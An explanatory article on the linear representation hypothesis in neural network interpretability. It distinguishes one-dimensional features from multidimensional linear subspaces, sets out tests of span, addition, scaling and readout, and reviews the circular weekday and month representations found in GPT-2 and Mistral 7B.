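# Multidimensional linear subspaces and genuinely nonlinear features in neural networks

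## How "linear" came to cover two different claims

The most quoted form of the linear representation hypothesis is that a neural network represents each property of its input, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in the space of its internal states. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, relies heavily on this hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for papers using the phrase found 2 new ones in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

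Some of those papers report confirmations and others counterexamples, but they often mean different things by "linear". One claim, the one-dimensional claim, is that every feature lies along a single direction. The other, the generalised linear representation hypothesis, is that a network's internal state is a sum of features, where each feature lies in a low-dimensional subspace and grows in length as it gets stronger. If a network places the days of the week on a circle in a plane, the one-dimensional claim is false, but the generalised hypothesis may still be true.

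### The vocabulary

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer has an activation vector at each input position, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the state of layer 7 at the word "Tuesday" is one point. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these vectors, such as which day the text mentions.

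A direction is a line through the origin of that space, given by a vector of length one. A famous example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if a fixed step led from male words to female ones. The result is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, reached 75% on one test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. A linear subspace is a flat region through the origin that contains every sum and every multiple of its vectors. For example, adding an "east" vector and a "north" vector in all possible amounts fills a plane.

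Researchers study features by reading activations and by changing them. To read them, they train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activation vectors. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum plus a constant, and a threshold if the answer is yes or no. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on vision models in 2016. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the probes extracted features such as the presence of a cat or a dog more and more easily in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Showing that requires an intervention, which changes an activation during a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, when Anthropic, an AI company, turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the bridge.

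Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 90% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference is less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

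A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the small language model Pythia-70M, for example, this method revealed a feature for words that begin with "w".

### The definition of 2022

The modern use of the phrase goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space", and then spelled this out. Each feature *i* has a direction $W_i$, and a number $x_i$ gives how strongly the feature is active. The activation vector *h* is the weighted sum

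$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

If $W_1$ stands for French text and $W_2$ for legal text, a French contract might give $3W_1 + 2W_2$.

The one-dimensional claim comes from the phrase "a corresponding representation direction". "Direction" is singular, so each feature gets one vector and one number. The plus signs and the multiplication make the claim linear, because two features together give the sum of their separate vectors, and doubling a feature's strength doubles the length of its vector.

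Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a feature's value is an angle θ and it contributes $x(\cos\theta\, U + \sin\theta\, V)$, where *U* and *V* are vectors at right angles. This contribution adds to those of other features and scales with *x*, but it traces a circle as θ changes, so no single direction can represent the feature. Now suppose that French alone moves the activation by $x_1W_1$ and legal language alone moves it by $x_2W_2$, but the two together produce $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_1x_2W_3$. Each feature by itself stays on a line, but the features do not add, because the term $x_1x_2W_3$ appears only when both are present.

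A defender of linearity can reply to the second case that "French legal text" is a third feature with direction $W_3$, so the sum still holds. Elhage and colleagues already concede this point when they write that linearity "depends on what you consider to be the features". The hypothesis is therefore hard to test until someone fixes the list of features, because almost any failure of addition can be treated as a new feature.

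The paper's main reason for expecting linear representations also supports the two claims unequally. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a simple nonlinear one, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a feature stored in a curved code would need more layers. This is a good argument that a weighted sum can read features, but a much weaker one that features are one-dimensional, since a weight matrix can read two coordinates in a plane as easily as one on a line. The paper referred readers with this question to an appendix titled "What about Multidimensional Features?", but Anthropic never published it.

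### The exchange of 2024

In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues at MIT posted "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". They had used sparse autoencoders to search the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features with more than one dimension, and had found days of the week and months of the year in order around circles. They argued that such a circle is irreducible, meaning roughly that no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

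Engels and colleagues split the linearity hypothesis into two claims: that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and that a model's state is a sparse sum of those representations. They dispute only the first, although their paper's title suggested a broader attack on linearity. Their replacement keeps the sum but allows features to have more than one dimension. In the one-dimensional version, each feature contributes a vector times a number, $v_i f_i$. In theirs, it contributes $V_i f_i$, where $V_i$ is a matrix with a few columns and $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, and the subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal.

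Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, replied in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He took responsibility for the confusion and wrote that the old definition "conflates two importantly different claims", of which mathematical linearity is the deeper. He gave mathematical linearity two conditions. The first, composition as addition, requires that a feature can be added to other features. It is sufficient, but not strictly necessary, for the feature's region to be orthogonal or nearly orthogonal to theirs. The second, intensity as scaling, requires that a feature at lower strength be the same vector, only shorter.

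The scaling condition requires each point on a multidimensional feature to lie on a ray from a common zero point. Distance along the ray measures strength, so only a change in direction can change the meaning. Halving the strength of "Tuesday", for example, should leave its direction unchanged. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function be able to read a feature's intensity, up to some noise, but left open whether this belongs in the definition.

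On Olah's account, the older evidence from probes and steering vectors that seemed to find single directions survives, because it was always evidence for mathematical linearity. Someone who probes for one fixed value, such as Tuesday, is looking for one ray of the circle, and a ray is a direction. This seems right for a single value, but it lumps reading and changing together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why that is risky. If we stretch one axis of activation space to twice its length, we can adjust the later weights so that the network computes exactly what it did before. Researchers add a steering vector to the activation, so its entry on that axis must double, while a probe multiplies the activation, so its entry must halve. The two are therefore different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of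 the same length, and success with one does not by itself establish the other.

The MIT group then renamed their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They explained in a footnote that the circles are linear in that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. This settles the dispute over the title but does not quite meet Olah's standard, because showing that a plane contains the points leaves both of his conditions to be checked. For example, a circle can lie in a plane even if its radius has nothing to do with how strongly the text concerns weekdays.

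Engels and colleagues describe the outcome as a consensus around the two-part hypothesis. This looks optimistic, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026) still found no agreement on the correct formulation. The paper also raises problems for both sides of the exchange. It reports that ordered circles like the one for months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional, so a circle on its own does not refute the one-dimensional claim. It also describes features that code a value. If a network stores the cosine of an angle along one direction, doubling that number gives a different cosine, or an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same cosine. Such a feature is one-dimensional but does not fit well with the claim that scaling a feature changes its intensity.

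In September 2026, the survey by Lee and colleagues listed the weekday circles among features "whose representations are inherently non-linear", alongside a recurrent network's code that distinguishes stored items by magnitude. Both are counterexamples to the claim that features are one-dimensional, but only the magnitude code casts doubt on the claim that representations are sums of features.

### All features, or only some

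A month after Olah's note, Lewis Smith drew another distinction that readers easily mistake for Olah's. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separated a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, since finding many features that are directions is little evidence about the features nobody has found.

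Smith's question is how many features behave a certain way. Olah's is what that way of behaving is. The answers combine freely:

| | Some or many features | All or nearly all features |
|---|---|---|
| Each lies along a single direction | Weekday circles are no objection | Irreducible circles are an objection, and a serious one if they are common |
| They add and scale, in one dimension or several | Weekday circles are no objection | Weekday circles are no objection if they add and scale; features that fail to add would be |

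Smith mentions Olah's broader notion of a linear representation in a footnote and thinks most of the essay's arguments would still hold under it.

The words "or the vast majority" matter more than they seem to. Lee and colleagues drop them when they restate the strong form, and on their wording one irreducible circle refutes it. On Smith's own wording a handful of circles among millions of directions would leave it standing. The weak form has the opposite defect, because hardly anything could refute it. As the survey notes, evidence about one feature does not carry over to the next, and new models keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested. (Other authors use the same adjectives differently: in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) a "weak" linear representation is one where a flat boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it.)

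### Why the difference matters

If some features turn out to be multidimensional, Olah expects most interpretability work to "adapt with little change". Sparse autoencoders are a fair test of this expectation. Training penalizes an autoencoder for each dictionary vector it uses, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar vectors instead of two that span the plane. Anyone who counts dictionary vectors will then count the same feature many times. Engels and colleagues left the autoencoder unchanged and added a step that groups dictionary vectors pointing in similar directions and treats each group as a candidate feature.

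A failure of addition would do more damage, and the clearest place to see it is in the weights. The next layer multiplies the activation vector *h* by a matrix *M*. If *h* is a sum of features, then

$$Mh = x_1 MW_1 + x_2 MW_2 + \dots$$

and a researcher can ask what *M* does to French text and, separately, what it does to legal text. For a feature in a plane, a matrix with two columns takes the place of $W_1$ and the reasoning goes through unchanged. If *h* is not a sum of features, the product does not split up this way, and knowing what the weights do to each feature alone no longer tells anyone what they do to both together. In that case, Olah writes, "it's back to the drawing board", starting with the question of how to think about weights at all.

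## Four tests for whether a representation is linear

Researchers can separate the two claims with four measurements on the same activation vectors: how many linear dimensions a feature spans, whether it combines with other features by addition, whether a longer vector represents the same feature more strongly, and what a weighted sum of the activations can recover. A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others, so a paper that runs only one can show linearity in only one sense.

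A simplified week will serve as the example. The seven days sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday as day 0, so that day *k* is at the point

$$p_k = (\cos\theta_k,\ \sin\theta_k), \qquad \theta_k = \frac{2\pi k}{7}$$

The circles in real models are less regular, but with even spacing the arithmetic is exact.

### Span: how many flat dimensions hold the feature?

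The circle that represents the days of the week has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies a point on it. Its span dimension is two, because the smallest flat region that contains it is a plane. The claim that features are one-dimensional is about span, so the circle contradicts it, provided that the plane does not just hold two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call this condition irreducibility.

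Saying that a feature lies in a linear subspace is informative only if the subspace is small relative to the number of points. If you subtract the mean from any *N* vectors, the results sum to zero, so the first *N* − 1 determine the last, and together they span at most *N* − 1 dimensions. Seven weekday vectors therefore always fit in six dimensions after centering, even if they are random. Finding that they fit in two is informative, because that is guaranteed only for three or fewer vectors.

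The usual way to estimate the span is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has a variance λ, and the first *k* directions hold the share

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

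of the total. The span dimension is then the smallest *k* whose share reaches a stated level, such as 99%. For the simplified week, the first two variances are ½ each and the rest are zero, so two components hold everything. Seven random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions have six variances of nearly equal size, so their first two components hold about a third. A plot of weekday averages in which two components hold 40% of the variance is thus weak evidence of a plane, however round it looks.

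The choice of level matters because a variance cut-off can discard structure that the next layer can use. In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah warned against dismissing the later components as noise when the early ones give a clean picture, because that noise "may be essential to achieving the correct geometry". For example, if we lift Monday, Wednesday and Friday out of the plane by 0.2, the first two components still hold about 99.1% of the variance, so a researcher with a 99% cut-off would report a flat circle. Yet the next layer can pick out exactly those three days with a threshold at a height of 0.1. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two in-plane coordinates can do this, because a straight line cuts a circle into two unbroken arcs and the three days are not neighbours.

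PCA misses the lift because the lift hardly changes the distances between points. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains that running PCA on a table of correlations amounts to arranging the points to preserve the distances between them as well as possible. Raising Monday by 0.2 increases its distance from Tuesday by less than 3%.

Circles found in real networks also have structure outside the plane. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) re-examines the weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B. The points form a ring in the first two components, but the curve also weaves up and down along the third. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports a similar undulation for the months in a small autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text. Neither result shows that the network uses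 the third component, but anyone who calls these circles two-dimensional should state the error of that approximation.

There is stronger evidence that an important feature can account for little variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses a linear regression from a feature's value to the activations to measure the share of variance the feature accounts for. It distinguishes this share from the feature's computational role, which is what the feature contributes to the output once the network has computed it. In an example from *Representation biases* (2025), a network's last layer used an easy feature and a hard one in the same way, for a yes-or-no classification. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components clearly separated the points by the easy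 feature but showed no clear influence of the hard one. The 5% was not noise, because the network had to output both features.

### Addition: does one feature shift the activation by the same vector whatever the others are?

This test is much older than large language models. As *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recounts, Smolensky proposed in 1990 that the representation of a conjunction, such as "French and legal", is the sum of the representations of its parts. The general form is the sum from Engels and colleagues, in which a matrix $V_i$ places each feature's list of numbers $f_i(x)$ in activation space, with a constant vector *c* added:

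$$h(x) = c + \sum_i V_i f_i(x)$$

Researchers can test this form without knowing any $V_i$ or $f_i$. They choose two features, one with values *a* and *a′* and the other with values *b* and *b′*, collect activation vectors for all four combinations while holding everything else fixed, and compute

$$D = h(a,b) - h(a',b) - h(a,b') + h(a',b')$$

If *h* is a sum of one term that depends only on the first feature and another that depends only on the second, each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and *D* is zero. The reverse also holds. If *D* is zero for every choice of values, we can fix *a′* and *b′* and rearrange the equation to get

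$$h(a,b) = h(a,b') + h(a',b) - h(a',b')$$

which is a sum of the required kind. Geometrically, the four points form a parallelogram. The famous word analogy is this test applied to gender and royalty: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly when "king" − "man" − "queen" + "woman" is zero.

A circular feature can pass this test. Suppose the weekday in a text contributes a point on the circle and the language contributes a step along some other direction. Switching from English to French then moves all seven days by the same vector, so *D* is zero for every pair of days. By contrast, in the earlier example, French and legal language together add the term $x_1x_2W_3$, so $D = W_3$ when both features switch between 0 and 1.

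With real activations, *D* is never exactly zero, and small noise in each entry can make it long when there are many entries. Suppose each activation has 768 entries with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and a researcher averages 24 texts for each of the four combinations. Even if the features add perfectly, *D* will typically have a length of about 1.1, which is more than the radius of the circle. The length of *D* therefore means little without an estimate of how long noise alone would make it.

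*Everyone Was Right* (2026) applies a version of this test to words. The paper splits a language model's representations into a share due to the individual word, a share due to its class and a share due to the interaction between them, which is whatever the first two don't account for. It checks that the measure recovers a known answer by applying it to constructed vectors with a preset amount of each part, in 252,000 runs that vary the noise, the number of dimensions and the number of observations. A check like this seems sensible before claiming that features do or do not add.

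The researcher has to choose the two features in advance, and all four combinations have to exist. If the two features never occur together, there is no $h(a,b)$ to measure, so this test can't check whether they add.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) instead measures whether features' effects on a model's behaviour add up. It keeps different subsets of a sparse autoencoder's features, measures the model's response to each subset, and fits a formula that gives every feature one fixed effect. The additivity residual is the fraction of variance in the responses that the formula fails to explain.

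Additivity in behaviour is a different property from additivity in activations. The paper guarantees a residual of zero only if the rest of the network is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the states tested. Suppose two features each add 1 to an activation, and a later neuron outputs only the excess over 1. Each feature alone produces an output of 0, but both together produce 1. The behaviour is not additive even though the activations are, so a large behavioural residual is no evidence against additive composition in the activations.

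### Scaling: does a longer vector mean the same thing more strongly?

Modell and colleagues write the activation in a form that keeps strength and meaning apart:

$$h(x) = \sum_i \rho_i(x)\, v_i(x), \qquad \rho_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \lVert v_i(x) \rVert = 1$$

The number $\rho_i$ gives the strength of feature *i*, and the unit vector $v_i$ gives its value. In the circle example, Tuesday might be at $0.5\,p_1$ when the feature is weak and at $2\,p_1$ when it is strong.

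A direct test needs texts in which the same value is present to different degrees. The researcher subtracts the zero point $h_0$, which Olah allows a constant bias to shift away from the origin, and checks whether

$$\frac{h - h_0}{\lVert h - h_0 \rVert}$$

stays the same as the strength changes. Other features must stay fixed, because their contributions would change the direction too. The alternative is an intervention: multiply the feature's contribution by two and see whether the output shifts towards more of the same thing.

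The intervention has to scale only that contribution. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, points out that multiplying the whole activation vector scales the wanted signal and the interference from other features by the same factor. Many transformers also apply RMSNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a fixed length and would undo the change.

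It is harder to say what strength means. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes properties that come in degrees from those that do not. For a property such as politeness, a longer vector could mean more politeness. Tuesday does not come in degrees, so a longer vector for it is better understood as stronger evidence that Tuesday is relevant to the next word. Researchers need to measure this evidence independently of the vector's length. Otherwise the test is circular, because a longer vector counts as a stronger feature by definition.

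Many published plots can't be used for the scaling test. Modell and colleagues, for example, rescaled the Mistral activations to length one before plotting them. This is reasonable for studying the order and shape of the points, but it removes the differences in length that the test depends on.

A one-dimensional feature can still fail the test, as the stored cosine described earlier does. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* suggests that language models' representations of cities may have a similar component for the cities' coordinates. If a network stores a city's latitude *z* as the vector $zW$, doubling the vector for Cairo (30 degrees north) gives the latitude of Oslo.

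An extra dimension would fix the problem. If the network stores latitude as

$$s\,(W_0 + zW_1)$$

then each latitude has its own ray, and a change in the strength *s* moves the point along that ray without changing *z*. A code with a span of two can therefore satisfy Olah's scaling condition where a simpler code with a span of one does not. (The code that some recurrent networks use, which tells stored items apart by magnitude alone, fails for the opposite reason: length carries all of the meaning.)

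### Readout: what can a weighted sum recover?

A linear readout has the form

$$g(h) = w \cdot h + c$$

where *w* is a list of weights. For a yes-or-no property, the lenient standard is that *g* is above a threshold when the property is present and below it otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* contrasts this with a stricter standard, on which *g* must return the feature's value with an error of at most some small ε on every input.

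Later layers can more easily combine features that pass the stricter test. If two readouts each return 0 or 1 with an error of at most 0.1, their sum is near 2 only when both features are present, so a threshold of 1.5 detects when they are. If the readouts are only positive when a feature is present and negative when it is absent, one might be 100 and the other −1, and the sum of 99 would wrongly suggest that both are present.

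For the simplified week, we can read out Monday by taking each point's first coordinate, which is its score along Monday's direction. The last column of the table gives estimates of the day's number from the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error.

| Day | Number | Angle | Score for Monday | Best linear estimate of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 2.00 |
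| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | 4.00 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other six days, and rotating the direction by the appropriate angle does the same for any other day. Seven linear probes, one per day, would therefore all reach 100% accuracy.

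The angle is another matter. If the weight vector has length *r* and points at angle φ, its score for a point at angle θ is

$$w \cdot p(\theta) + c = r\cos(\theta - \varphi) + c$$

As θ goes once around the circle, this score rises once and falls once. Every score except the maximum and the minimum therefore comes from two different angles, and we can't tell from the score alone which one produced it. With only seven points, we could choose φ so that all seven scores differ and then look up the day in a list, but the lookup would be a nonlinear step.

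The best linear estimate accounts for 66% of the variance in the day numbers, but it gives Monday the number that belongs to Wednesday, and Sunday the number that belongs to Friday. The points are perfectly regular, though a researcher who saw only the 66% might conclude that the network stores the day imprecisely. Two weighted sums recover the cosine and sine of the angle exactly, and an arctangent, which is nonlinear, turns them into the angle.

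So asking whether "the weekday" is linearly readable makes little sense without naming the property to read. There are 128 ways to divide seven days into a "yes" group and a "no" group. In the plane, a threshold can produce the 44 in which the "yes" group is a run of neighbouring days, all of the days or none. These include "weekend" but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". Modell and colleagues illustrate the general point with a quantity $z$ between 0 and 1. If the network stores $z$ and $z^2$ along separate directions, a weighted sum can compute any quadratic function of $z$. This is one reason a network might bend a simple feature through more dimensions than its shape requires.

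### The tests can disagree

Consider two yes-or-no features, *a* and *b*, each equal to 0 or 1. Suppose the network stores them on one line as

$$h(a,b) = a + b$$

The four activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so *D* = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and the features add perfectly. But an activation of 1 can come from either feature, so no readout, linear or otherwise, can recover *a*. Now suppose the network uses three coordinates instead:

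$$h(a,b) = (a,\ b,\ ab)$$

The first two coordinates give both features exactly, but *D* = (0, 0, 1), so this code passes the readout test and fails the addition test.

The second situation arises easily in probing studies. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, discusses a code whose features are pairs of colour and shape, such as "red circle". A linear probe can predict "red" from such a code, but the article argues that we should not understand the code as having a "red" feature. If the colours are red and green, the shapes are circle and square, and each of the four pairs has its own direction, the probe can sum the two red directions. But changing red to green moves the representation of a circle by a different vector than that of a square.

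*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* studies the opposite case, where features add but are hard to read. It calls adding "linear representation" and being readable by a linear probe "linear accessibility", and shows that features can have both properties without orthogonal vectors. For example, it gives "happy" the vector (1, 0) and "cat" the vector (½, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart. The probe (0, 2/√3) reads "cat" without error because it is orthogonal to the vector for "happy", and the probe (1, −1/√3) reads "happy" without error because it is orthogonal to the vector for "cat". Accurate reading depends on each feature's vector being nearly orthogonal to the probes for other features. The example illustrates Olah's remark that orthogonal features are sufficient for addition but not necessary.

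Reading out many features linearly takes more dimensions than decoding them nonlinearly. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, out of a much larger number $m$. If the features add, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a space whose dimension grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The same paper proves that linear probes need a dimension that grows roughly with $k^2$ to work for every possible combination of active features.

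Vompa shows that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* is again enough if the probes only have to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. If there is no noise and feature directions are random, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions as enough to read a million features to within 0.5 with 99% probability when twenty are active. The quadratic requirement therefore seems to matter mainly for unlucky combinations of active features, although real features do not have random directions.

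Each day of the week stays on its own ray when its strength varies, but even then no linear readout in the plane can isolate Monday if the strongest day can be more than about 1.6 times as strong as the weakest. If Tuesday has strength 2, its score along Monday's direction is 1.25, higher than Monday's score at strength 1. Choosing other weights does not help. The point halfway between Tuesday and Sunday, both at strength 2, lies on Monday's ray at strength 1.25. A weighted sum gives this midpoint the average of the scores for Tuesday and Sunday, so if both days fall below a threshold, Monday at strength 1.25 does too.

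### Which tests the definitions require

Olah requires addition and scaling, sets no limit on span, and leaves open whether linear readout is required. He says that when features are one-dimensional and well separated, the other properties imply that a feature's intensity can be read linearly. For multidimensional features, he says this might have to be an extra requirement.

The circle supports his suspicion. Its seven vectors sum to zero at any strength, so the average score of a weighted sum over the seven days is always the constant *c*. No weighted sum can therefore return the strength for every day. A third coordinate solves this:

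$$h = s\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 1)$$

The new coordinate gives the strength *s* directly. It also makes individual days readable again, because the weights (1, 0, −0.8) give Monday a score of 0.2*s* and every other day a negative score. But if every text in a sample mentions its day equally strongly, the new coordinate is constant, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average.

Other definitions combine these tests differently. The multidimensional hypothesis of Engels and colleagues requires addition and a small span. It doesn't require scaling, because the list of numbers $f_i$ can be any function of the input and its length need not represent the feature's strength. Park and colleagues' 2024 definition, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, uses pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It requires that all such pairs belong to a shared subspace, that a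 linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a steering vector can change it. These requirements correspond roughly to span, readout and addition. Park and colleagues prove that a suitable inner product unifies the three, but only for a model's last layer. Their definition doesn't require scaling either, so a feature such as the latitude code $zW$ could satisfy it and still fail Olah's.

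## Days of the week as a circle in a plane

The weekday circle is the best-studied case of a concept that seems to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues claimed that language models place the days in order around a circle, that they use this circle to do calendar arithmetic, and that the circle is one two-dimensional feature instead of several one-dimensional ones. Later work has confirmed the first claim, narrowed the second and cast doubt on the third.

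### When is a plane one feature?

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding a plane does not show that a model has a single two-dimensional feature. For example, a model might store the latitude and longitude of cities in a plane, but these are two separate facts about a city. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether a candidate feature splits into simpler parts. The feature assigns a list of numbers to each input. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of these lists allows the numbers to be divided into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet either of two conditions.

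The first condition is that the groups are statistically independent, which makes the feature "separable":

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

The second is that the feature is a "mixture" of two kinds of input that never overlap, and *b* is always zero in one of them:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

Here δ(*b*) puts all the probability at *b* = 0. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis is a mixture, because a text about a poodle leaves the other breeds' axes at zero. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

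Points spread evenly around a circle are not separable, because if one coordinate is 1 the other must be 0, however we turn the axes. But the mixture condition, taken literally, makes seven exact points on a circle reducible. We can shift and rotate the plane so that *b* = 0 along the line through Monday and Tuesday, which contains two-sevenths of the days.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around some line. At the band width they used, the simplified week from the previous section has a mixture index of 2/7, or 29%, and an unbroken circle has one of about 22%. By this score, a circle with something between the days is somewhat less reducible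 than seven isolated points. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such scores measure a degree of reducibility, possibly a subjective one, and that the definition is purely statistical. It does not consider how the network uses the feature.

Under the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, a representation is a sum of low-dimensional features, as described in the first section, but each feature must be irreducible. Each feature is absent from most inputs, and there are many more features than the space has dimensions. Two subspaces count as nearly orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from the other is at most some small δ in absolute value.

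Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the size of the space. In their lower bound, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the largest feature's dimension, so moving from lines to planes divides it by four. Their upper bound is far higher. If the true number is close to the lower bound, a network can represent many more features by using as few dimensions as possible for each.

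### Searching for circles

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped similar sparse-autoencoder vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at their principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 vectors into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. Three clusters contained circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order.

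The two scores identified the same clusters. The weekdays ranked 9th of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. But the ranking depends on the rule for combining the scores. Under another reasonable rule, the weekdays came 8th, the years 12th and the months only 105th.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the same approach gave about 2,700 clusters. The roughly 2,000 that were examined again included days and months, now with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

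Engels and colleagues found only five clear circles among about 2,500 clusters, and say they do not know why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise some high-scoring features, their clustering may have missed others, or most such features may have more than two dimensions. There may also be few to find, in which case the result would not refute Smith's strong hypothesis.

### Does the model use the circle?

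To find out, Engels and colleagues needed a task in which moving around a circle would help. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day or month and every duration up to a full cycle. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Weekdays (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
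| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right. GPT-2 does no better even though it has both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 are one month early.

The authors then changed the circle during a run. To make Mistral treat "Monday" as "Thursday", they proceeded as follows:

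1. They collected the activation vectors at the word for the starting day, over all the prompts, and kept the first five principal components.
2. They fitted a linear probe that turns these five numbers into two, as close as possible to the cosine and sine of the day's angle.
3. They set the two numbers to Thursday's position on the circle. This position comes from the label "Thursday" alone, and not from a run in which the prompt contained the word.
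4. They set everything else in the activation vector to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of "Monday" could reach the later layers.
5. They let the model finish, and compared the logits (the scores it gives to possible next words) of the old answer and the new one.

In symbols, if *W* extracts the five components, *P* is the probe, $P^+$ is its pseudoinverse and $\bar h$ is the average activation, the new activation is

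$$h^* = \bar h + W^\top P^+\big(\text{circle}(\text{Thursday}) - P W \bar h\big)$$

They made 294 such substitutions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and compared the results with three baselines. One copied the whole activation vector from a run with the new day, one copied only the first five principal components, and one replaced the whole vector with the average. In early layers, setting two numbers worked almost as well as copying the whole vector, particularly for weekdays. It usually beat copying five components, but that comparison is not quite fair, because copying five components left information about the old day in the rest of the vector. The effect faded from about layer 15, because by then the model had copied the starting day to the end of the prompt.

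The authors trained the probe to find a circle, so the probe could have created it. To check this in Mistral, they intervened in the plane that the autoencoder clusters had already picked out without being trained to find a circle. At layer 8 this was only a little weaker than using the ordinary probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58 (lower means a stronger shift to the new answer). The autoencoder's plane held up better when they applied both layer 8 planes to layer 6, giving −2.32 against 0.03 for the probe's.

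Finally, they tested points off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral. They used 100 angles, at distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the radius, and recorded which day the model ranked highest for each point. They concluded that the model reads the starting day from the angle.

### What the arithmetic runs on

On a conference poster, Engels and colleagues summarised these experiments as "Yes, the circle is causal!" Their paper went further and called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. This suggests that the model gets from Monday to Wednesday by turning two-sevenths of the way around the circle. They had some evidence for this, because when they fitted Mistral's activations at the end of the prompt with one term for the starting day and one for the duration, the remainder formed a clean circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the model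 might be doing trigonometry.

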